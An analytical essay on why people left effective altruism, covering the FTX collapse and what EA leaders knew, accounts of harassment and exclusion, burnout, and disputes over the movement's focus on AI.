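The reply that there was only one bad actor overlooks that several people committed the fraud and that hbesceli's complaint is about those who had vouched for its leader. But Katz was right about the evidence. The essay relies on hbesceli's acquaintances, some social media posts and a 2022 Twitter poll. Its strongest material is the account of the grants programme that hbesceli ran. The essay also doesn't settle Van Nostrand's bet, because hbesceli no longer spoke for CEA by then.

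### Did the leaders know?

When people say they don't trust the leaders, they may mean that the leaders knew what Bankman-Fried was doing, should have known, or would not explain themselves afterwards. People often make all three complaints at once, and a reply to one can seem to answer the others.

Some effective altruists knew about the fraud. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Nishad Singh, a senior FTX executive, both pleaded guilty, and Singh had learned by mid-2022 that Alameda was using customers' money. None of these accounts contains evidence that leaders outside the companies knew. One commenter on the Forum argued that if those leaders had known, prosecutors would have heard about it, since several insiders were cooperating and could expect lighter sentences for naming others.

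Leaders had heard about a dispute at Alameda in early 2018. According to William MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), the firm was losing money and a group of managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out, but he refused and they left. They described him to MacAskill as reckless, bad at handling conflict and determined to double down when he should have accepted a lower return. MacAskill concluded that Bankman-Fried might be hard to work with and that Alameda would probably fail.

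TIME had reported that the departing managers wrote a document accusing Bankman-Fried of "misreporting numbers" and predicting that he would lie for his own gain. Four people told the magazine that Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill and two other leading figures about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty. An anonymous commenter asked MacAskill why his summary mentioned only faults of management. Van Nostrand, who was about to quit, added that she understood the managers had fallen out with Bankman-Fried over whether to tell investors about $4 million that Alameda had misplaced. Ben West, who had been one of those managers, looked up the agenda for their buyout meeting and found nothing like that on it. He remembered Bankman-Fried mainly as a bad chief executive who played video games during their meetings.

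MacAskill had shown a draft of his account to several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment, and they told him it was accurate. The witnesses evidently left for different reasons and remember different warnings. Leaders probably heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, but how plainly they were told, and by how many people, is disputed. Even in the harshest account, what they heard fell well short of revealing the later fraud. FTX did not exist until 2019, so nobody in 2018 could have warned that he was taking its customers' deposits.

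A former Alameda employee also told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MacAskill said he had no memory of threatening anyone. He said he had since asked the person concerned, who did not think he had meant to intimidate them. He recalled that the heated conversation was about something else.

MacAskill's post also bears on Torres's allegation that he lied about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived. MacAskill had visited the luxury complex in the Bahamas and knew about the $30 million penthouse. When he asked Singh about it, Singh said it was the only suitable place to house staff. Bankman-Fried shared the flat with nine others, cooked for himself and dressed badly, and MacAskill estimated that Bankman-Fried's share of the cost was about 0.01% of his wealth. He thought the Corolla that Bankman-Fried drove was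 an honest signal that he planned to give nearly everything away. This is MacAskill's own account of his beliefs, but in it he saw a warning sign, asked about it and accepted a poor answer.

### Should they have known?

One effective altruist wrote in reply to Carey, "We got used." Someone who lends a car to a man who then uses it to flee a robbery has helped to cause the crime, but their fault was misjudging him, and experienced people often misjudge con artists. Professional investors put money into FTX. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 1.3% chance that it would default on any customer funds during 2022. People who had left Alameda in anger came to think they had been wrong. Some took Future Fund grants or traded on FTX, and at least one kept a large part of their savings there.

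The former Alameda staff's return looks like strong evidence that there was no wrongdoing to notice. But one commenter pointed out that staying on good terms with FTX also kept people close to its money, and that those who stayed away suffered professionally. The former staff may have sincerely changed their minds, responded to the incentives, or done both without being able to tell how much each mattered.

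Carey accepted that most effective altruists were victims, but he thought some had been negligent. Some knew that Bankman-Fried was in a relationship with Ellison while he told the public that FTX and Alameda were entirely separate, and some knew that he did not live as frugally as his image suggested. They gave away FTX money before it was safely in a foundation's bank account. As Carey recalled, they also invited Bankman-Fried to important meetings while the government was investigating him.

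Carey's critics replied that all this looked damning only in hindsight. They argued that a person running a small charity broke no rule by hearing that Bankman-Fried was dating Ellison, thinking it sounded bad for the business and doing nothing about it. They also doubted that anyone wanted a norm of publishing every piece of unflattering news about an acquaintance. When another member asked which meetings Carey meant, he could say only that he was going from memory. The relationship is his best example, because it contradicted a specific public claim about how the two companies worked, but disclosing it would have revealed a conflict of interest and not theft.

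Carey also argued that effective altruists were statistically overrepresented among fraudsters. They number roughly ten thousand, about one in a million of the world's population, yet he attributed to them about a tenth of the worst financial frauds in history, which would make them overrepresented by a factor of 100,000. The calculation doesn't single out effective altruism, because Bankman-Fried belonged to many groups of about ten thousand people, including those who lived nearest to him as a child, and each would show the same ratio. One commenter argued that the size of a fraud is mostly luck, so the right thing to count is people willing to commit one. The world produces at least a dozen of those a year in finance alone, and EA had produced one. Carey later compared effective altruists with startup founders, which is fairer and gives a much smaller ratio, but still depends heavily on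 a single enormous case. The direct evidence is stronger, since by his account effective altruists supplied most of Alameda's early money and staff.

Jonas V, a Forum member who checked his old predictions, had put the risk of FTX losing customers' money at 10% a year in November 2021. At that rate, the risk over three years would be about 27%, which is high for a movement planning its future around one company. He cut his estimate to 5% a year the following March. He had been thinking of hackers and bad investments rather than fraud, and he lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy. He told one person about several of his worries, but later found that the person had forgotten most of them. He also approached CEA's community health team, which was short of resources. He thought several people each had some of the relevant information but never combined it.

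The strongest charge of negligence is that leaders failed to ask basic questions about how FTX was run. MacAskill wrote that it would have helped a great deal to know how badly the company was managed, since it had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. A prospective adviser to its foundation could have asked about all three. CEA had announced in February 2021 that an outside firm would check every donor who gave more than $20,000 a year, but commenters were still asking in 2024 what checks anyone had made on Bankman-Fried. A philosopher could not be expected to uncover a fraud that Sequoia missed, but MacAskill could have found out whether FTX had a board before he praised Bankman-Fried on podcasts. He has since accepted much of this criticism, writing that he had been too trusting and that he hated having helped Bankman-Fried's reputation.

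### Why did they say so little afterwards?

MacAskill gave his fullest public explanation in April 2024, 17 months after FTX collapsed. He had drafted a post within weeks of the collapse, but his lawyers advised against publishing it and told him that things would be clearer by January. He had another draft ready by March 2023. Effective Ventures had by then hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX, and Mintz objected that his statements might influence other witnesses. He recalled the firm saying that it had nearly resigned over the draft. The investigation ended that December. He wrote that he still did not know what the right decision would have been, but wished he had realised at the start that it would all take years.

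This is a convincing explanation of one man's conduct. Someone who had advised the Future Fund could face lawsuits that would be expensive even if they were baseless, and most people would follow their lawyers' advice. It is less convincing for the organisations. A commenter called Jason argued that a charity's lawyers protect its legal interests and give little weight to whether its supporters can trust it, so its board has to weigh that separately. He also suspected that a lawsuit would have forced Effective Ventures to disclose embarrassing material, because organisations that have made a bad mistake tend to have some. That risk gave its board a reason to keep quiet, but the silence also led others to wonder what it was withholding.

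Another commenter, who had worked for 20 years in a multinational company, defended the silence. He or she argued that any admission that EA should have done better would sound to the public like a confession, so EA should say that Bankman-Fried had defrauded it too. Jason answered that outsiders would not believe this just because effective altruists repeated it. He added that a company following the usual crisis plan would also have quickly cut ties with everyone close to the scandal, guilty or not. EA's leaders had reasonably declined to do that because it would have been unfair, he argued, but they could then hardly refuse a public investigation on the grounds that companies do not hold them.

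It was also unclear who owed anyone an explanation. Carey described MacAskill as EA's main leader. MacAskill wrote that he was not its leader and that it should not have one, although he had come to think that CEA should take charge of managing the movement. Rob Bensinger, another Forum member, thought the uncertainty was worse than clearly having a leader or clearly having none, because everyone waits for somebody else to act. A member who felt betrayed in 2023 could write to CEA, Effective Ventures, MacAskill or Open Philanthropy, and all of them could truthfully reply that they did not speak for EA.

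MacAskill's post satisfied some of his critics. Oliver Habryka, who had long wanted leaders to reflect in public, called it productive and thanked him, though he disagreed with parts of it. Others wanted an independent inquiry into EA's dealings with Bankman-Fried. On 1 May 2024, Van Nostrand asked whether MacAskill planned to answer the questions people had left under the post. She got no reply there, and around that time she announced that she was leaving EA.

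In November 2023, just after the OpenAI crisis, an organiser of EA's global conferences published a defence of the movement on the Forum. She wrote that everyone had felt betrayed by FTX and that she had been tired and heartbroken, but she did not want people to conclude from a terrible year that EA was bad. She argued that poverty, factory farming and the dangers of AI were as urgent as before, and said she had seen kindness and honesty in the community that its critics never described. These are good reasons to keep donating, and perhaps to keep going to conferences, but they do not address what the leaders did. One reader complained in the comments that nobody who had enabled Bankman-Fried had stepped down. Another pointed out that MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who had run the Future Fund, had both left the boards of Effective Ventures. MacAskill, however, said he left because he had been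 staying out of so much FTX-related business that he could no longer be much use as a trustee.

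## Accounts of culture, exclusion and burnout

FTX was only a small part of the story told in *My lament to EA*, which a woman posted on the Forum under the name kta. Replacing every leader who had vouched for Bankman-Fried would have done little for her. She had joined EA at university, thrilled to find the "altruistic nerds and geeks" she had been looking for since grade school, and she thought she had done some good there. Five years later she had burned out, and for a while she hardly recognised herself.

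kta, a woman of colour from the Global South, had generally felt supported and was grateful for it, but she also remembered feeling stupid as the only girl in a room of mostly white men discussing "white political problems". Jobs were limited, and visas made them harder to get. When she promoted EA, people advised her to make it look prestigious. One student then seemed fully committed to her university group, disappeared, and later admitted to having been excited by the position and by how EA looked. While money was still plentiful, a community builder who was asked about the growing funds for longtermist causes replied, "We go to where there is funding."

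Her worst experiences involved particular people. She wrote that members of her local group had spread untrue things about her, and that CEA's community health team had not helped when she approached them. At one EA conference she saw a certain person in a workshop, had a panic attack and needed to leave. She passed up opportunities that suited her because of who else would be there. Readers can't check what these people did, because she named nobody and kept most of the events private, but she is the best witness to how it affected her.

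EA's leaders often ask for criticism, but kta believed, from what she had seen behind the scenes, that people who criticised the movement openly could quietly lose opportunities and friends. She gave no examples. After she posted, many people wrote to her, all privately, to say they felt the same way. Some had already left. Their choice to write privately fits her claim that people are afraid, though some may just have been tactful.

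She decided to stay in her research field but leave the community. She started calling herself "EA-adjacent", kept her friends, and still expected to use the Forum for work. In the comments she said she had been much happier and more productive since writing the post. If so, her field gained from her departure. The field had lost out earlier, when she was still a member and was turning down work to avoid people, and a count of departures would not include that loss.

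### The priority given to elite universities

The commenters mostly discussed one of her lesser grievances. A few years earlier, CEA had decided to concentrate its support for student groups on Ivy League and other top universities. Until then, kta had defended EA against accusations of elitism. She understood the reasons for the decision, but reading about it disheartened her, and she felt less "worthy" of being in EA. People had also told her that anyone who wanted to work on biosecurity should probably focus on the scientific superpowers, which made it harder to plan a career from where she lived.

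A member of CEA's groups team replied that she had worked with kta and was sorry to see her go. The policy had made her uncomfortable too when she first heard of it, but she defended it. She believed that most people with extremely impactful careers would come from outside the top universities, but that these universities had the highest concentration of people who would go on to be influential, partly because of unfair advantages. Both could be true if, for example, ten top universities had 20 such students each and a thousand others had two each. The others would have 2,000 in total and the top ten only 200, but an adviser with time for one student group would still find ten times as many at a top university.

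This is a good reason to send a scarce adviser to a top university first, but a weaker reason to spend far more money there, because each extra dollar does less for a group that already has plenty. Another commenter thought overall rankings were too crude, and knew someone who had chosen a university with a better department but a lower overall rank, and had since learned that EA organisations marked people down for this. A CEA employee who had started a group in Chile with CEA's help wrote that most of the team's efforts went into support that any university could use.

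kta was sad that so many people were debating the policy, since she had already said that she accepted the reasoning. She had been trying to explain how it felt, and thought the debate rather proved her point. CEA could have broken the news more gently, but some of the hurt was probably unavoidable. A movement that ranks careers by their expected impact will keep telling some of its members that they matter less to its plans.

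### The women's posts of November 2022

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan read EA's books and blogs as a student in India, then moved to San Francisco and volunteered at its conferences. She told TIME that three times in one year, men at informal EA gatherings tried to persuade her to join a "polycule", a network of people in polyamorous relationships. When she declined, she said, they shamed her or told her that monogamy was less rational. After an incident of sexual harassment that she has declined to describe publicly, she wrote a Forum post about EA's treatment of women. It appeared in November 2022, as FTX was collapsing.

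In the discussion of her post, *Women and Effective Altruism*, she called for funders and employers to avoid conflicts of interest, and for groups to remove any organiser who used events to hit on women. She also wanted action against people who retaliated after a sexual rejection, and more encouragement for women to go to the police instead of relying on arbitration within the community.

One commenter pointed out that a ban on hiring people with conflicts of interest could hurt women. More than 70% of effective altruists were men, according to a 2020 survey that TIME cited. In a group of 700 men and 300 women, 90 male-female couples would include 30% of the women but 13% of the men. If employers refused to hire anyone whose partner already worked there, they would turn away women at more than twice the rate of men. The commenter suggested letting partners take the job but keeping people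 out of decisions about their own partners.

A woman who had spent several years in EA circles agreed that the mixing of work and private life was especially bad for women, but thought the post made the worst behaviour sound more common than it was. She later wrote that Gopalakrishnan's edits had addressed much of this concern. Other women said they had experienced nothing like it. One, using an alternate account, described men who dismissed her ideas or explained her own subject to her. She said these were a minority of her experiences, but enough to make her wary of events.

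The post's treatment of polyamory caused the most bitter argument. One commenter called the post bigoted for suggesting that women in polyamorous relationships were unhappy and that polyamorous men were especially likely to be predators. Gopalakrishnan replied that she had written "many", not "all". The comment made her feel very unsafe, and she asked the moderators to take the post down.

In *What happened to the "Women and Effective Altruism" post*, Haupt (2022) asked on the Forum where the post had gone. Gopalakrishnan replied that the responses had felt like a mob, and that after a day or two she had realised the community would not act. Critics objected when she called the post "heavily downvoted", since it had a net score of 64. But it had drawn more than 200 votes, and she recalled that about 75 were against it. The post had more support than her phrase suggested, though it still met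 a lot of hostility.

Gopalakrishnan announced that she would leave the community. She wrote that other women had already left AI safety and EA because of similar problems, which was why they were not on the Forum. Their leaving would be a direct loss to AI safety, but her account is second-hand and she did not say how many women she meant. In later comments, she refused to accept lower status in EA for being monogamous, and said that self-respecting people would not put up with it. She also disagreed with many effective altruists about AI, which she thought was very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

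Soon afterwards a 22-year-old student who helped lead her university's EA club wrote her own Forum post. She had been involved for 14 months. She had heard that some men she knew had made a list ranking the EA women in the Bay Area they wanted to sleep with, and a man had told her that he had scheduled a one-on-one meeting at a conference because he found the other person attractive. She wrote that she was 89% certain EA had "an emotions problem", and admitted that she was imitating the Forum's style so that people would take her seriously. She stayed to press for change, but wanted nothing to do with the community if it kept demeaning women and protecting high-status people.

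The student also objected to the way people had treated a woman who died in 2018 after accusing several of them of sexual harassment. Several people who had known the woman replied that some of the accusations were false, though they thought she had believed them. Others said that CEA had investigated and acted in one case. After hearing from one of her critics in private, the student accepted that the response had been more careful than she realised. She didn't withdraw her account of what she had heard from men she knew, which the correction didn't affect.

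### TIME's article and the community health team

Gopalakrishnan was one of the seven women whose accounts TIME published the following February. Another, Sonia Joseph, began reading EA blogs when she was 12. In 2018, while she was a student starting a career in AI research, she met a prominent man in the field who was nearly twice her age. She said he argued for relationships between older men and very young women as a way to pass on knowledge, and she felt he was grooming her. She moved away from EA partly because of how it treated women, and called it "misogyny encoded into math".

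A third woman said that an influential man had arranged to fly her to Britain for a job interview. When she arrived, she found that he expected her to stay at his home, where he told her that he needed to masturbate before seeing her. His role in EA included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs. If she objected, she risked offending the man who was both her host and her contact for the job, and who could help or hinder her later applications.

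Julia Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years at CEA, ranging from uncomfortable remarks to serious allegations. If there are about ten thousand effective altruists, that is one complaint a year for every 500 of them. The figure is weak evidence of whether EA is worse than other communities, because many people who suffer harassment never report it and some of those accused had only a slight connection with the movement.

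In August 2022, Wise explained on the Forum how her team weighed the harm to an accused person if a complaint was wrong against the danger to others if it was right. She wanted to act on bad behaviour but also to give people "a second or third chance", and she preferred to impose restrictions as privately as possible. Privacy protects innocent people from rumours, but the person who complained may hear very little about what the team has done, and outsiders can't tell whether it has acted.

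The team responded to the article on the Forum, case by case. It thought one of the men was probably someone CEA had banned from its events almost five years earlier, who had since become a critic of EA. It had decided a year earlier not to admit another of the men to events, and had offered his accuser help. It knew of no record of two other cases. It had also written to Gopalakrishnan after her original post to ask whether she wanted to share more. The team's main sanction was to keep people out of CEA's conferences, but much of the alleged misconduct took place at events in private houses, where this could do little.

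Some members tried to change the culture without waiting for CEA. On 15 November 2022, Ngo asked in *Brainstorming ways to make EA safer and more inclusive* (2022) for concrete ways to prevent harassment instead of only dealing with it afterwards. The woman who directed EA's New York group offered to discuss what had happened there, and Gopalakrishnan replied that she had ideas and was willing to help. A few days later, Gopalakrishnan had given up on getting anything done through the Forum.

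### When one community supplies everything

Avoiding someone can be harder in EA than at a tennis club, where most people could just find another club. Suppose Ruth, the invented engineer, had split up with a housemate who worked in her office and advised the fund that paid her salary. If she moved house she would still see him at work, and even if she changed jobs too, he might review her next grant application. Their friends would hear both stories and might side with him, and he would probably be at any conference where she went to find another funder. To be sure of avoiding him, she would have to leave EA altogether, even if she had no complaint about anyone else in it.

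The same ties might keep someone in the community through a long spell of bad treatment, so that her eventual departure would look sudden. Because she believes her work reduces the chance of a catastrophe, she might also tell herself that her own unhappiness matters little by comparison. Her friends could reason the same way about the man who treated her badly. kta had heard people excuse someone's horrible comments because of the good that person had done or might still do.

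The man would be just as entangled as Ruth, but he would have less reason to leave if he had the more senior job. The ratio of men to women adds to the problem. If a larger share of the women than of the men date within the community, a larger share of the women will also have a former partner to avoid, even if both sexes behave equally well.

Residents of the Victorian house in San Francisco similarly had to judge between the man and woman who ran it, and then live with whoever stayed. In late 2021, an ex-girlfriend of the man accused him of sexual misconduct. His co-leader, who said that he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, told the other residents and recommended that he step down. According to both women, the residents turned on the co-leader. He denied the allegations and accused her of using them to keep control of the house.

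TIME saw the document in which the residents discussed what to do. One had written that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which implied a 27% to 96% chance that "you are living with someone who has done something horrible". The arithmetic is correct for a household of about 31 people. The chance that all 31 are innocent is 73% (0.99^31) if the rate is 1%, and 4% (0.90^31) if it is 10%. But this estimates the chance that at least one randomly chosen housemate is guilty. The residents had to decide about a particular man whom two women had accused, and the estimate didn't take those accusations into account.

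The residents brought in a mediator who worked in tech. She recommended that both leaders step down, though only the man had been accused of misconduct. In the end, only he resigned. The accuser felt strongly discouraged from going to the police and remembered that much of the discussion was about the man's career. The mediator told TIME that people had misrepresented her words, and that she often advised against involving the police because it could traumatise victims again. She said she believed the women but had not handled everything perfectly. An outside investigator might have reached the same view of the facts, but would not have had to keep the peace in the house.

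Friends and work outside the community make a partial exit possible. Toner had urged people to keep such ties for this reason, and kta wrote that having her main support outside EA had been crucial to her sanity.

### A student organiser who left, and a student who came back

In *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (mathbabe, 2024), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke to a former student organiser she calls E. E studied philosophy at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, where a friend drew E into EA. E and another member then started a campus chapter of One for the World, which asks students to pledge at least 1% of their future income to effective charities. The organisation hired E after graduation, and E spent almost two years coaching student leaders elsewhere.

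E came to see much of EA as self-indulgent, a way for people who enjoyed philosophical puzzles to feel that discussing them was a real job. E also disliked the constant attention to how people spent each extra hour. Senior figures hired young assistants eager to work in EA and had them pick up laundry, on the grounds that their own time was better spent on AI. E thought this reasoning worked well for choosing charities, but left no room for love, community or art when people applied it to their whole lives.

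E found the recruitment of students "terrifying", but had also seen the results of a gentler approach. One for the World asked students for very little, and some cancelled once the money began leaving their bank accounts. Other groups recruited fewer students but persuaded them to rebuild their careers around EA. Groups that asked more of a 19-year-old were more likely to change that person's life, but they also left the student with more to lose by changing their mind.

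mathbabe published the interview as a friendly conversation, in which O'Neil offered some theories of her own and E largely agreed with them. E is a good witness to One for the World and the St Andrews group, but admitted to knowing little about AI safety. E's guess that at least 80% of effective altruists were straight white men was also much too high. In the 2020 survey, 71% were men and 76% were white, which would make white men about 54% of the total if the two were unrelated, before leaving out those who weren't straight.

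E still gives away 1% of income and thinks One for the World does good work, but has no interest in EA conferences or the Forum. E kept good relationships with everyone from the job. E thought it helped that One for the World was only on the edge of EA and could distance itself from the movement as the scandals came out. E had never worked on AI safety, so the field did not lose a worker.

*There and back again* (LotteG, 2024) describes a temporary exit from EA. LotteG discovered EA in the autumn of 2016, as a first-year physics student who wanted to make the world better but had no idea how. A few months later LotteG was "all in", but by the following summer, five years before FTX collapsed, had cut nearly every tie. By March 2024 LotteG had an EA job in operations and EA friends again.

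Anyone counting departures in 2018 would have included LotteG, who later returned. LotteG did not explain what caused the break and was "not fully sure" how the return came about, so the post is a poor guide to why people leave or come back. LotteG did credit the years away with completely resetting the relationship with EA, and with building the confidence and balance that made the current job sustainable.

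The rest of the post was advice to graduates. LotteG thought too many of them chased prestigious employers, when a smaller, little-known organisation might teach them most of the same skills with less stress. Junior jobs at EA organisations drew many applicants but often consisted of tasks nobody else wanted. LotteG's examples were managing an inbox, ordering food for the office and, as in E's account, doing other people's laundry. LotteG had recently gone through six or seven hiring rounds at EA organisations, been rejected four times, and coped by expecting to fail. Others might take each rejection as a judgement of their worth and eventually give up on EA, without anyone having mistreated them and perhaps without ever writing about it.

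### What people mean by burnout

Someone who says that EA burned them out may have worked too many hours, felt that they could never do enough, or been mistreated by a particular person. In principle, overwork is the easiest of these to fix, because an employer can hire more staff or cut a project, and a tired person can take a holiday. These accounts also document it the least. kta mentioned working hard and a repetitive strain injury, but neither she nor E said how many hours they worked.

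Time off helps much less when someone believes that people die for every hour they don't work. One former devotee wrote on the forum LessWrong that the root of their suffering had been a philosophical mistake, the belief that an outside moral authority imposed an unlimited obligation to help. Their therapists had treated the pursuit of effective altruism as a pathology, so the writer stopped seeing them. Shorter hours would not have removed the obligation, and a therapist who dismissed it without engaging with it could not help either, so the writer had to stop believing in it.

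Harri Besceli, who managed grants at the EA Infrastructure Fund, was less sure how to divide the blame. EA had once felt like "home", but after a long bad spell Besceli felt a bit like a foreigner there. Changing antidepressants had helped, but Besceli did not think depression was the whole explanation, and believed that EA's culture had interacted badly with their psychology. Besceli warned against projecting personal neuroses onto the movement, but also against projecting too few of them, since other effective altruists seemed to have similar problems. Besceli kept the job and credited people outside EA with making it easier to live by EA's principles.

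People who have been harassed need someone with the authority to investigate and, if necessary, remove the harasser from the workplace or conference. Rest or a change of philosophy won't protect them from harassment. Advising them to set better boundaries can make things worse, because it treats someone else's conduct as their own failure to cope. Besceli, however, did not describe being harassed, so banning a harasser would not help in that case.

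kta seems to have needed help with all of these problems. She was physically worn out, she had felt bad for years about not being the stereotypical effective altruist, and she was afraid of meeting certain people. She could rest and give up trying to fit the mould without anyone's help, but as long as those people kept coming to the same conferences, the only way she could be sure of avoiding them was to stay away herself.

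## Accounts of leaving over artificial intelligence, from opposite sides

Other people left mainly because of how effective altruists had decided to respond to AI, but they disagreed about what was wrong with that response. Some thought the movement had become absorbed in AI at the expense of everything they had joined for. Others thought AI was as dangerous as the movement claimed, and were appalled that so many of its members were friendly with the companies building AI.

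### Too much AI

In *Why I'm leaving*, a short, mild farewell posted on the EA Forum in June 2024, the author described "a story of growing apart". Years earlier they had been excited to find a community that used reason and science to help others. Since then they had watched its attention move from concrete projects and policy work to existential risks, and then to the "potentially enormous effects of possible technologies on hypothetical beings". They understood the reasoning, but it no longer appealed to them.

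The post's one real argument is that effective altruists kept raising the expected value of their plans by accepting ever smaller chances of ever larger results. Suppose one project is certain to save 100 lives, while a gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The gamble has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so it looks ten times better, although it will almost certainly save nobody. A gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion future people looks ten times better again. Anyone who always chooses the highest expected value ends up backing gambles like these instead of bednets, and the author thought that a movement which did this too often "loses its soul".

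This worry is fair for some longtermist research but applies less well to AI safety. Many people in the field put the chance of an AI catastrophe at ten percent or more, and expect to be alive if it happens. They may be badly wrong, but they are not multiplying a tiny probability of disaster by a huge population. The tiny probability is the chance that any one person's work will make the difference.

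An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the author could change what they saw by following charities and development economists on Twitter and hiding topics they disliked on the Forum. A community builder answered that this would not change which projects the funders chose. The community builder wrote that most newcomers arrived through 80,000 Hours and came away feeling that they had to go into AI to have any impact. Several people had been telling the community builder the same things as the author "on a frequent basis", and some were already leaving.

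The harshest response came from a reader who strongly downvoted the post because it "merely restates some commonly held conclusions" without the evidence or experience behind them. The reader added that a named person with a known history might have told people something new. (The author had posted under a user name, which disappeared when they deactivated the account.) The reader was right about the argument, since the author complained of "questionable actors" and speculative research without naming any. But if the conclusions were common enough to tire a regular reader, that is some reason to think other people were leaving over them too. The community builder also said that others were leaving for these reasons, but didn't give a number.

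The author planned to keep donating and supporting concrete projects, but without the label. They considered their contributions to the Forum negligible, and the post gives no sign they had ever worked on AI.

### Yarrow Bouchard's two farewells

Yarrow Bouchard had a much longer history with the movement. She became interested in its ideas before they had a name, and later helped run her university's EA group for a few years. In a Forum post in early 2025, she wrote that she still cared about animals and about finding cost-effective charities, but that her heart wasn't in effective altruism anymore.

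The first reason she listed was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. She strongly disagreed with predictions that it would arrive soon. But 80,000 Hours and William MacAskill had both turned almost entirely to AGI, and it had dominated the Forum for a while. As she put it, "so now I just disagree with most of what effective altruism is about".

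She had about ten other complaints, so AI was not her only reason for leaving. She disliked the culture of LessWrong, the forum on rationality and AI risk, which she thought had taken over EA's own. She also disliked the jargon and how a clever blog post could become conventional wisdom without anyone testing it. She was disgusted by how some members had responded to reports of sexual harassment and racism, and to the allegations against Nonlinear. One reader thought she was wrong about Nonlinear, and recalled that her own comment criticising the organisation had scored around 200, with roughly three readers agreeing for every one who disagreed.

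A year later, Bouchard (2026) told the story at much greater length in *The sad decline of effective altruism*, an essay on the blog Strange Cosmos, and ended by wishing the movement a peaceful death. Reletter's directory entry for the blog, *Strange Cosmos by Yarrow Bouchard*, lists her as its only author, and the life story in the essay matches her Forum profile, so the post and the essay are one person's testimony.

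She says she found Giving What We Can when it was still a Facebook group and was one of the first people to take its 10% pledge. Her doubts started long before FTX collapsed. In 2016 a representative of the Local Effective Altruism Network, which advised student groups, told her and her co-organiser on Skype that the movement would "solve all the world's problems in priority sequence". She says he also advised them to make students feel that their worth depended on how much they contributed. Many of those students were her friends, and she found the idea repugnant.

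Bouchard makes the unusual criticism that longtermism has little substance. Émile Torres, by contrast, thinks it is dangerous. If 8 trillion people will live in the future, they outnumber the 8 billion alive today by 1,000 to one, and someone might conclude that economic growth matters 1,000 times more than they had thought. Bouchard can't see what that person should then do differently. The practical proposals that sound sensible, such as watching for asteroids and preparing for pandemics, are older than the word "longtermism". So is the argument about future generations, which she traces to a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. She writes that MacAskill's Forethought Foundation spent six years and millions of dollars without finding a single promising new intervention, and she expects his current subject, "AGI preparedness", to be just as unproductive.

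She makes a good case that longtermism wasn't new. But a multiplier can change what people should do even if they learn no new ideas. If preventing extinction is 1,000 times more valuable than a donor believed, and bednets are as valuable as the donor believed, the donor has a reason to move money from bednets to asteroid defense.

The best reply to the essay came from a commenter who pointed out that most EA funding still appeared to go to global health and animal welfare. The largest grant the commenter could find in Open Philanthropy's AI category went to a Georgetown University centre that advises policymakers on technology and security, which is a conventional thing to fund. The commenter also thought Bouchard was the overconfident one, since many well-informed people had signed a public statement that AI could cause human extinction. In October, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*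 (Olvera, 2026) offered a similar defence of the movement. GiveWell estimates that it has helped save about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children. Olvera wrote that many effective altruists, even in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

These figures are strong evidence that effective altruists have not abandoned the poor, but they weigh less against Bouchard's complaint, because she already regarded GiveWell as the exception to the decline. In 2025 she missed having a community where she wanted to talk about such things, and a movement can spend most of its money on global health and farm animals while steering most of its newcomers into AI. Still, she may remember the good years as better than they were. One reader of the 2025 post looked up Open Philanthropy's grants and found that the year's spending on poverty and animals was on pace to be well above the 2015 level,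 though below the 2018 level. The reader conceded that two months of data wasn't much.

Bouchard's objection to talk about AGI depends on her forecast, which she was still defending on the Forum in November 2026. She reminded readers that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had predicted in 2000 that superhuman AI would arrive by 2020 at the latest. She compared its supporters to the Jehovah's Witnesses who sold their houses because they expected the world to end in 1975. That is a reason to distrust those particular forecasters, but it is weak evidence about current systems. Bouchard also called large language models a dead end and wrote that they "aren't improving that much", though she granted that they had become important in coding and some mathematical research. Progress in both areas had been so fast that year that her claim that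 the models weren't improving much was hard to defend.

She has an open offer to bet a small sum, for charity, that AI is in a financial bubble that will burst within about seven years. In November she was still looking for someone to take the other side. Even if she won, AI could still be dangerous. People kept using the internet after the dot-com crash, although, as she noted, internet companies took about ten years to regain their share prices.

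According to Reletter, one of the replies she hears most often is that the world should spend money on AGI safety just in case. That seems right, since even a 1% chance of losing control of AI would justify a research field. But it would be a much weaker reason for a careers service to drop nearly everything else.

There is no sign that Bouchard ever worked on AI safety, so the field did not lose a worker when she left. It may have lost some of the students and donors whom an enthusiastic organiser would have brought in, but her group had concentrated on global poverty. One commenter under her essay looks more like a missed recruit. This person discovered EA at college, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out and now works in AI robotics, but finds all the conviction about an AI god or demon "intellectually unserious". A friendlier community would probably not have won this person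 over, because they objected to the argument.

### Holly Elmore and the wrong kind of AI work

By her own account, Holly Elmore was a leader in effective altruism for a decade. She organised for the movement at Harvard and then worked at Rethink Priorities, an EA think tank. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a running collection of short Forum posts, Elmore (2022) was at first worried about politics. Campaigning rewards people for arguing one side, and in June 2022 she suggested that effective altruists keep their discussions well apart from any campaigns they ran.

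Elmore did not leave because of FTX. That December, she wrote that she was "wrecked" by what had happened, but asked other members not to tear down one another's organisations in their dismay. She expected the movement to survive and wanted people to heal and grow stronger together.

In 2023 she wanted her next job to be campaigning for a pause in the development of advanced AI, and this led to her break with effective altruism. She has written that it forced her to quit the job she had, and that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring the idea. She later founded PauseAI US, which organises protests and tries to build a grassroots coalition for a pause.

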